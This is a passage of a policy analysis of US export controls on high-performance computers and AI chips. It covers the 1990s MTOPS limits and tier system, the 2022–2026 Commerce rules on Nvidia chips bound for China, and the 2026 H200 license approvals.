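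The January rule excludes military users, as the export regulations define them, and companies on certain lists. The Pentagon's list, which mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, is not one of them. Officials could therefore approve a sale to Tencent without breaking the rule, but they had to judge how much the Pentagon's view should count.

### What the approvals show about deliveries

A license allows a sale but does not require anyone to complete it. The BIS tables list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11. Later evidence comes from officials, Nvidia and people in the trade.

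On February 24, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then increased, and in the three months to October 25 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family.

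In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

China had meanwhile set up its own controls. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August the Chinese government was issuing import licenses case by case, and that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running trained models. A sale therefore needed discretionary approval from both the American government, which worried that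 the chips would help China too much, and the Chinese government, which worried that Chinese companies would come to depend on them.

Many of the chips seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November, according to people who spoke to Reuters for AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under US law the waiting chips have already reached China.

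The stockpile estimate fits poorly with the other figures. At least 300,000 of the approvals went to AMD, so Nvidia's share by May was at most 580,000. Unless the estimate is too high, some of the H200s in Hong Kong must have come under later licenses or by another route. Nvidia's revenue also looks too small for the estimate. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip, so $2.4 billion would pay for about 70,000 chips. Sales in the previous quarter were even smaller. Nobody outside the companies and the two governments can say with confidence how many licensed chips China has received, but the number in use on the mainland is probably far below 879,868.

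BIS had already approved these sales, and China's import controls account for much of the shortfall in deliveries, so the shortfall is not evidence that American review worked.

### Did individual review add anything?

The best argument for individual review is that officials can act on facts about the buyer. Under the January rule, they receive information about the buyer's remote customers, screening procedures and building security, and the reviewing departments can add their own intelligence. Officials can then reduce the size of an order, attach conditions that suit the buyer, or refuse a sale that passes every numerical test.

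The released records offer some support for this. Officials did not approve everything that met the limits, and they cut the largest requests heavily, approving 75,000 of the 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba. Nvidia's spokesman said that the review lasted more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, also thought the figures showed that the process was working, since officials had approved only about one chip in four.

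But the approved quantities look much less individual than one might expect. Seven of the nine approvals in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips. ServerNews reports that Baidu and BYD, which received less, got everything they asked for. A simple formula reproduces the whole table:

Chips approved = the smaller of the request and 75,000

BIS has not announced such a limit, and the pattern may have another explanation. Accounts of Tencent's request conflict. ServerNews says officials granted it in full, but Nvidia had originally applied for 445,000 chips. Nvidia may have submitted a smaller application after learning what officials would accept. Either way, the ride-hailing company DiDi, the video app Kuaishou and a company on the Pentagon's list all ended up with the same quantity from a single supplier. If officials were applying a quota, they could have published it, and companies would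 have known in December what they learned months later.

Officials may still have tailored the conditions, even if not the quantities. For example, Tencent might have had to accept inspections that DiDi did not. The statements from Nvidia and BIS describe no condition specific enough to test this.

The evidence on how well officials examined the buyers is mixed too. According to the House committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Because the rating never varied, it could not help officials distinguish between sales, and they would have had to investigate for themselves. Several Nvidia applications also named companies that the committee considers possible fronts for smuggling. *The New York Times* later found that two of these companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, had empty offices and ties to companies under US sanctions. Individual review is supposed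 to catch such buyers, which a fixed limit on chip speed or quantity would never do. But the applications do not prove that officials missed the warning signs, because the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, spoke only of what it would mean "if" BIS had approved sales to the two companies.

BIS says that several agencies took part in the decisions. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve sales faster, which suggests that officials were not entirely free to decide for themselves.

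Details of the 2.56 million chips that officials had not approved by May would reveal more about the value of individual review than details of the approved ones. That total may include refusals, reductions to orders and applications still awaiting a decision. If officials refused particular buyers because of what they had learned about them, individual review achieved something that a quota of 75,000 could not. But a published limit would have had the same effect if officials mostly cut large orders to a standard size. BIS says it gave Congress information on denials as well as approvals, so committee members may already be able to tell which happened.

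## Performance limits on computer exports before AI chips

The United States controlled computer exports by speed long before AI chips existed. Through the 1990s it required licenses for computers above a fixed speed limit, which it had to keep raising as ordinary computers reached it. For a few years it also let sellers decide whether their buyers were dangerous.

### From a list of machines to a number

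In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. Until the mid-1980s an American company needed the Commerce Department's approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. The controls on supercomputers worked well. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports few known cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used one during the Cold War. Personal computers were harder to control because factories in many countries made millions of them. In January 1985 Commerce lifted controls on some of them for the first time, including the IBM PC-XT.

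Japan had begun to make supercomputers, so in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their export controls. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This measure estimates a computer's peak speed from its hardware, so companies could now work out for themselves which of their products counted as supercomputers. Officials still decided whether to allow each sale above the threshold, and they could demand safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine.

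Within two years, some office workstations exceeded the 195 MTOPS limit. The limit rose to 1,500 in February 1994, although the Clinton administration had wanted 2,000.

Exporters also disliked the reviews. According to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, they most often cited the American company Cray's attempt to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review, by which time India had built its own supercomputer. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had slowed India's nuclear weapons work, and that no foreign rival had taken the sale, since India had to build the machine itself.

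### The four tiers of 1996

CoCom dissolved in 1994, and in January 1996 the United States introduced a new system that sorted countries into four tiers. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, sets out the limits:

| Tier | Countries | License needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and those of Western Europe | Never |
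| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa and those of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programs |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

The performance limits were bright-line rules, but other parts of the system depended on judgment. Officials had placed each country in a tier by weighing six criteria, including its weapons programs, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. They also ruled on license applications for computers above the limits. For a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS going to a tier 3 country, the need for a license depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military, and the exporter made that judgment.

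### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had tried to give the numbers a basis that anyone could check. They argued that a speed limit makes sense only if three things are true. Some important military work must need very fast computers, hostile countries must be capable of doing that work, and governments must be able to control the computers. A limit should then lie between a floor and a ceiling:

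Floor = the faster of (a) the best computer that governments cannot control and (b) the best computer that countries of concern already have

Ceiling = the lowest speed needed by any important military application that lies above the floor

A limit below the floor burdens sellers without stopping anyone. A limit above the ceiling lets buyers freely get a computer good enough for at least one dangerous application.

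The study based the floor on how small, cheap and easy to upgrade each computer was, how many units its maker had sold, and through how many dealers. It assumed that a successful model becomes impossible to track about two years after its launch. It based the ceiling on interviews with engineers about the smallest computer on which they could usefully do their work. In mid-1995 the floor was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield applications at about 10,000, so a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would have met both conditions.

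But the gap was closing. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Once the floor passes an application, export controls can no longer deny anyone the computer for it, and the next application above the floor sets the ceiling. If no important application remains above the floor, no valid limit exists. Some famous military work was already below the floor. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report by Congress's research service, that engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Building such an aircraft also requires advanced factories, which are much harder to acquire than the computer.

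The government's 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers matched the study's ceiling. Its 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers was well below the floor, so the government was trying to control computers that were uncontrollable according to its own study. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen the military limit.

GAO also criticized the study itself. The researchers had not calculated the cost of tracking computers more closely, and their tests were vague. For example, they put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. They had examined only American military applications, because the US government had not systematically collected information on how other countries used such machines. GAO's companion report, *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998), found that American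 companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market. Their only global competitors were three Japanese firms, and tier 3 countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign makers.

That last finding is only a limited objection to the study, because GAO asked whether foreign companies could replace American sellers, whereas the Stanford researchers worried mainly about American computers resold by dealers and previous owners. The forecast of the floor also held up well. In August 2000 the government expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. The missing information about foreign military users was a more serious gap, because without it nobody could tell whether the ceiling was at the right level.

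In a more pessimistic follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Plenty of military work still used fast computers, but it had become hard to find work that was extremely important, that a hostile country would probably attempt, and that would be seriously delayed without computers whose export could be controlled.

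### When sellers judged their buyers

The tier system left exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian or military, which they were badly placed to do. Some industry and government officials told GAO that, especially for sales to China, companies could not reliably tell the two apart without information that only the government had. A company that concluded its buyer was civilian could ship at once, while one with doubts had to apply for a license and might lose the sale.

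Officials had refused requests from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to sell powerful computers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had obtained American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics, a California manufacturer, had sold several computers of about 4,500 MTOPS to the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory without a license. The company's chief executive said that the Russians had described the work as environmental science and that the company had not recognized the laboratory by its official name. Johnston notes that a Commerce Department handbook for exporters and the laboratory's website both identified it as a designer of nuclear weapons.

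IBM computers turned up at another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. GAO counts 17, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States wanted the machines back, but after two years of negotiation it agreed to let Russia move them to a new commercial computing center in the same town.

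The guilty plea alone does not show that the tier system was flawed, because a company willing to break the law may break any rule. But officials reviewing applications had identified the Russian ministry as a bad customer, and the exemption allowed computers to be shipped without any official reviewing the sale. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for stricter controls, called this a "dishonor system" and told Congress that the government would probably not have known about the Silicon Graphics sale if Mikhailov hadn't boasted of it. A single limit of 2,000 MTOPS for every Russian buyer would have required a license for those computers, whatever the company believed about the laboratory.

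Resale made the sellers' task even harder. Exporters had to report who would use each computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but GAO found that some had named dealers instead, and one had listed "resale" as the intended use of several machines. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a distributor in Hong Kong. The computer went back to the United States that November.

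### Ten days to object

In a defense law that President Clinton signed in November 1997, Congress took the decision about buyers away from the companies. From February 1998 an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to consider the sale, as did the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until it merged into the State Department in 1999. If any of them objected in writing, the exporter had to apply for a license and go through a full review. Otherwise the sale could go ahead, unless it needed a license for another reason.

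This arrangement combines a threshold with individual review. The computer speed that triggers a notice and the ten-day deadline are fixed, but officials use their judgment to decide whether to object. A notice takes exporters much less time than a license. The arrangement suits cases like Chelyabinsk-70, where an official with the right list could have recognized the buyer in minutes, but ten days may not be enough to investigate an unfamiliar dealer. The license exception for "notified advanced computing" works much the same way for some AI chips today, with a deadline of 25 days instead of ten.

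The law also required American officials to check on every such computer after delivery. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that these visits can confirm where a machine is but not how it is used, and that users can easily hide what they run. The inspectors had no special training in computers, and China did not accept visits until June 1998.

### How quickly the limits rose

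The government raised the limits for tier 3 countries five times in the six years after it created the tiers. The dates below are those on which it introduced or announced each limit:

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (before the tiers) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
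| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

Military buyers had a lower limit, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, until the government applied the same limit to everyone in August 2000. The civilian limit multiplied by 27 between 1996 and 2002, which means that it doubled about every 15 months on average. Ordinary hardware was improving quickly as well:

| Date | Ordinary hardware | Rating | Civilian limit at the time | Limit ÷ rating |
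|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Personal computer with a Pentium II chip | 408 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS | 17 |
| August 2000 | Fastest mass-market processor | 3,000–4,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS | 7–9 |
| January 2002 | Itanium server processor | 6,500 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | 29 |
| 2004 | New desktop computer | 6,000–12,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | 16–32 |

The limit rose nearly 30-fold, but it usually equaled the performance of 10 to 30 ordinary processors. It fell below that range in 2000, when processors improved faster than the government revised its rules. By then a single mass-market processor was faster than the fastest computer a Chinese military buyer could have bought without a license in 1996.

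Officials based the limits on what companies were about to sell. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was just above the performance of the eight-processor computers due in early 2001, and the limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. Officials probably chose the 2026 speed limit for AI chips bound for China in much the same way.

In the Stanford method's terms, the government tracked the floor and paid little attention to the ceiling. Congress required the President to justify each increase by describing every military use it would make possible. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), the President's report for August 2000 covered 22 applications, although the 1998 follow-up study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The President argued that most tier 2 and tier 3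 countries could not put such computers to military use. His officials based this claim on the follow-up study, although that study stated that it lacked the information to judge.

Congress made the notice requirement particularly slow to change. The President could raise the speed that triggered a notice only six months after reporting to Congress. President Clinton announced in August 2000 that it would rise to 28,000 MTOPS, and the change took effect on February 26, 2001. By then he had already announced a license limit of 85,000 MTOPS. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the hardware controls altogether but kept them because the law required it. The House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law in 2003.

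### Why clusters defeated the limit

The rules applied to single computers, so raising the limit more often would not have stopped users from linking many cheap ones into a cluster that works on parts of the same problem at once. By 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the license limit of August 2000. A buyer could have purchased three computers of the four-processor type expected that autumn. Each would have been exempt, with a rating of about 24,000 MTOPS, but their ratings would have added up to about 72,000. The cluster's real performance would have been lower, because linked computers lose time exchanging data.

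In December 2000 GAO called the whole system ineffective because users could link slower computers together. GAO relied partly on an analysis by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that linking the machines added only 10% to 30% to their cost. The software was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the necessary skills. A research center in India, a tier 3 country, had already built a cluster. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese users were also linking slower computers.

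According to the Livermore analysis, clusters reached at most about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers. They also took a lot of labor to run, and they were poorly suited to problems that cannot be split into parts and to battlefield systems that need an answer almost instantly. GAO acknowledged that a limit on single machines could still have worked for such applications if they were militarily important. One Defense Department idea was to control only the specialized supercomputers that could do this work. Industry experts estimated the market for these machines at about 300 a year.

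Buyers may also have upgraded computers after delivery. Johnston cites reports from 1997 that China had bought machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit for military buyers, and added circuit boards that took them well above it. In 1998, GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades, and they provided no evidence that any country of concern had made them.

MTOPS had become a poor measure even of a single computer. The rating depended mainly on the processor's clock speed and did not reflect how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory or move it between components. Experts who met in December 1997 found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

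GAO collected 12 ideas for improving or replacing the system. One was to count processors instead of measuring speed, although engineers disagreed on how to define a processor. Another was to require a license for any computer fast enough to join the published list of the world's 500 most powerful, so that the limit would rise automatically as those machines improved. A third was to rate each computer at the highest speed its buyer could reach by filling its empty slots. Most of the 12 ideas did not address clusters, and the government had not properly evaluated any of the 12.

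The United States replaced MTOPS in February 2006, after the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second, and multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, the type in traditional supercomputers, or by 0.3 for other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop. The weights made the measure stricter for specialized machines than for ordinary ones, but buyers could still link computers after delivery. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President had again not fully provided the military assessment that Congress required.

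### Lessons for AI chips

The weakness of limits on single machines also applies to AI. In the 1990s a cluster was often an inferior substitute for a supercomputer, but clusters are now the normal way to train large models, so a limit on each chip's speed does not cap a buyer's total compute. A company that cannot buy one fast chip can try to do the same work with several slower ones, using somewhat more electricity and more connections. The 2026 rule for China partly addresses this through its 50% cap and its individual licenses, which take account of quantity as well as speed. The 1990s limits did not account for how many exempt computers a buyer already had.

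However, AI clusters are much easier to control than the clusters of the 1990s, because they need specialized chips from very few suppliers, while the Indian research center could use parts sold worldwide. As a result, the floor is now much further below what the most demanding work requires.

A small number of suppliers may not be enough to make controls effective, though. American companies dominated the supercomputer market in 1998, but in 2000 GAO judged the controls ineffective because ordinary processors had become good enough to replace the machines those companies sold. AI chip limits could fail in the same way if widely available chips become good enough for dangerous training, or if China can make enough good chips of its own. The Stanford definition of the floor already includes the second possibility.

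The ceiling is harder to find for AI than it was for supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the chip controls aim to limit weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. In 1995 researchers could ask an engineer which computer a submarine design required, but nobody can say in the same way how much compute a dangerous AI ability will take. The ceiling also falls as better methods reduce the compute a given task needs, which Goodman and colleagues noticed with military software.

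Two of the ideas from 2000 have since become law in some form. The Defense Department proposed controlling computers by how fast they move data to and from memory, which resembles the bandwidth limit in the 2026 rule. Sandia National Laboratory suggested allowing exports of a computer only after its maker had sold a certain number at home, and the 2026 rule likewise ties exports of a chip to its American sales.

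The Russian cases are the best evidence of how far governments can rely on sellers. Silicon Graphics accepted that Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, was studying the environment. Nvidia and AMD similarly rated the risk of diversion as low in every application for China that Congress released. Officials now review those applications before the chips are shipped, but they did not review the sale to Chelyabinsk-70 before the computers left.

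## Performance limits on AI chips since 2022

The computer limits of the 1990s went out of date because ordinary machines became faster. The limits on AI chips have had an extra problem because Nvidia designed products specifically to fall outside them. BIS responded with new limits, and the tests have become steadily more complicated.

### The two-part test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first AI chip limits on October 7, 2022. A chip bound for China needed a license, with a presumption of denial, if it met both of these conditions:

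Operations per second (in trillions) × bit length ≥ 4,800

Data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 GB/s

The first quantity is essentially what BIS now calls TPP. The second is interconnect speed, totaled across all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory. Interconnect speed matters because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. Requiring both conditions spared many gaming cards, which calculate quickly but have slow connections. It also exempted any chip with slow enough connections, however fast it calculated.

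The drafters seem to have had one product in mind, Nvidia's A100. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just 4% above the limit. Its NVLink connections, which join Nvidia chips to one another, carry exactly 600 GB/s.

Nvidia announced a replacement for China, the A800, in November 2022. It calculated as fast as the A100, but its NVLink speed was only 400 GB/s, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations*. In March 2023 Nvidia announced the H800, a Chinese version of its newer H100. The H800 also had 400 GB/s of NVLink, and the standard slot connecting it to the rest of the server added 128 GB/s, for a total of 528 GB/s. The H800's TPP was more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it to ordinary Chinese companies without a license.

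### The revision of October 2023

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of uncontrolled chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its new rule dropped interconnect speed, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, identifies as the parameter Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. TPP alone could now bring a chip under control. The rule also added a second measure:

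Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only parts made with modern, non-planar transistors count. For data-center chips sold to China, the two measures worked together like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
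| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice to BIS |
| Anything lower | Anything lower | None under these limits |

The density limit stops a company from dividing a fast chip into several small ones. If Nvidia had made a chip with a quarter of the H100's speed on a quarter of the silicon, its TPP of about 4,000 would be under the main limit, but four of them would do the work of one H100. The smaller chip would still need a license because its density would be the same as the H100's, about 19. The density limit adds very little for the largest chips, because a TPP of 4,800 on a die the size of the H100's gives a density of 5.9, almost exactly the limit.

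The notification band, which covers chips just below the main limits, uses the license exception for "notified advanced computing", so officials can still require a license application. The exemption for consumer products also requires judgment, because a chip with a TPP under 4,800 is exempt if nobody has "designed or marketed" it for data centers, which can't be determined by measurement. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need only a notice.

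The 2022 calculation was not clear enough for a fixed threshold. Companies told BIS that they could calculate operations per second in several ways, so the 2023 rule spelled out the formula. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and uses the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises.

### The H100, H800 and H20 compared

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, appeared in press reports in November 2023, before the new rule had formally taken effect. The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, and the advertised 1,979 TFLOPS falls to about 989 when only dense operations are counted. The H20's speeds come from *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023). EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists a die of 814 square millimeters for the H200, which belongs to the same chip family as the H100 and H20. The densities below assume that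 all three chips have dies of that size.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, dense | 989 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 148 TFLOPS |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Interconnect, including the server slot | 1,028 GB/s | 528 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| October 2022 test | License | Exempt | Exempt |
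| October 2023 test | License | License | Exempt |

The H20's TPP was just under 2,400, where the notification band began, and about half the main limit of 4,800, though the chip is often described as just under the limit. Nvidia would have had to notify BIS if the chip's TPP had been 32 points higher or its density had reached 3.2. Nvidia could have offered a considerably faster chip after a 25-day wait, but it stayed below the band, presumably because officials might have used that time to require a license.

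Nvidia kept the H20's density down by leaving much of its large die unused, since unused silicon still counts toward die area. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the H20 has 41% fewer cores than the full H100. The smaller L20, which Nvidia prepared at the same time, seems to have been designed around the band's other edge, a density of 3.2. Its 8-bit speed of 239 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 1,912, and its die of about 609 square millimeters gives a density of 3.14.

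### Why memory bandwidth matters

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. This makes it poor for training but surprisingly good for running trained models.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, out of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. For a single user, the best possible speeds are therefore:

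H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB = 48 tokens per second

The arithmetic for 57 tokens per second, at two operations per parameter, uses less than 3% of the H20's 8-bit speed. The H20's advantage disappears when a company serves many people at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. By the same simple calculation, processing speed becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, since the chip also has to reread each user's text.

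The 2023 limits did not count memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 or any chip that matched it on either measure. In 2026 BIS included a bandwidth limit in the rule that covers the H200.

### Limits on memory and on what foundries may believe

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) had already announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. The test is again based on density, and a memory stack needs a license if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter. The control did not cover memory already built into a chip like the H20, so it mainly affected Chinese companies that wanted to buy memory for their own AI processors.

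Those companies also needed a foundry to make the processors, and a foundry may know only what its customer tells it about a chip's performance. BIS was concerned that some designers had misrepresented the performance and intended use of their chips, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). In October 2024, for example, the research firm TechInsights found a part made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC could not lawfully supply.

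In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore reversed the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that any chip made with an advanced process is a top-class data-center chip that needs a license. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways to overcome this presumption. In the first, an approved or authorized designer attests that the chip is below the limits on total processing performance and performance density. In the other two, either the foundry packages the chip outside China and other restricted countries or an approved packaging company packages it, and whichever company does the packaging attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

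A foundry can estimate the number of transistors from the design it prints, so a customer would find it much harder to lie about the count than about speed. The H200's die has 80 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS wrote these increases into the rule in advance, which it did not do for TPP.

Officials decide whether to approve a designer. According to Wilson Sonsini, since April 13, 2026, a designer that has applied for approval can count as authorized for only 180 days. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS also narrowed the other routes, depending on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered.

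### How the list of numbers grows

Each of these changes followed a similar pattern. BIS wants to limit dangerous uses of AI, but it cannot measure those from a data sheet, so it limits a specification that it can measure. A designer then reduces that specification as far as the law requires and keeps everything else that customers want. When officials see that the new chip is still useful, they add a limit on whatever the designer kept. Nvidia reduced interconnect speed but kept processing speed, so BIS controlled processing speed. Nvidia then reduced processing speed but kept memory bandwidth, which the government controlled next.

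The 2022 test for top AI chips used two numbers. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists ten in the early 2025 version: three for TPP, three for performance density, three for transistors and one for memory. This history fits Kaplow's point that evasion makes simple rules more complex.

Complexity creates its own problems. One company complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand even the 2022 rule, and that others would refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified some of the text. Broader limits also cover more harmless products. CSET notes that the 2023 version covered fast gaming chips and slower data-center chips as well as the chips needed for the most advanced models.

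### How long each answer took

| Chip | First public | Government response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | New limits, October 2023 | 11 months |
| H800 | March 2023 | New limits, October 2023 | 7 months |
| H20 | November 2023 | License requirement, April 2025 | 17 months |

The delay for the H20 is shorter if counted from when Nvidia could supply it in quantity. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* implies a delay of nine to twelve months.

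Nvidia moved much faster than BIS. The A800 and the first reports of the H20 each came about a month after the rule that prompted them. The A800's timing slightly overstates Nvidia's speed, because the government had described the coming limits to the company in a letter in August 2022. But slowing down a chip's connections is also far easier than getting several departments to agree on a new regulation. In late 2023 the press expected BIS to update its limits at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but even yearly updates leave buyers many months to stockpile. BIS had defended the immediate start of the 2022 rule by pointing out that a six-month grace period would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts, yet the A800 was then on sale for almost twice that long.

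### Leakage, or the rule working as written

Nvidia broke no law by selling these chips. Some people regard the sales as leakage, because Chinese developers got much of the computing power that the government meant to deny them. Others would say the limits worked, because the buyers got weaker chips than their American competitors. Which view is right depends on what Nvidia gave up in each design.

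For the H800, the evidence favors leakage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. The model's size and the amount of training text imply that the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In September 2025, the company said it had used 512 H800s, at a cost of about $294,000, to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention that January. These figures understate the resources used to develop the models, because they leave out earlier experiments and DeepSeek also owned A100s. They still show that a chip designed to comply with the 2022 limits could train a model close to the best of its day.

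The slower connections caused DeepSeek some trouble. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processor cores to manage communication, and they limited how many servers each piece of data could visit. Some of that work would have been necessary with H100s too, so DeepSeek lost at most 15% of the cores to the slower connections. That is a modest handicap, given that the rule was supposed to keep top-class training hardware out of China.

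The H20 has 85% less processing speed than the H100, and software cannot restore it. Training DeepSeek's V3 on 2,048 H20s at the same efficiency would have taken about a year. For training, the 2023 limits therefore did roughly what BIS wanted. DeepSeek has said that a lack of compute holds it back. Its founder called the chip embargo a bigger problem than money in 2024, and in December 2025 the company attributed gaps in V3.2's general knowledge to a smaller training run than those of the leading American models. Neither statement separates the effect of the chip limits from that of smaller budgets, although the founder's comes close.

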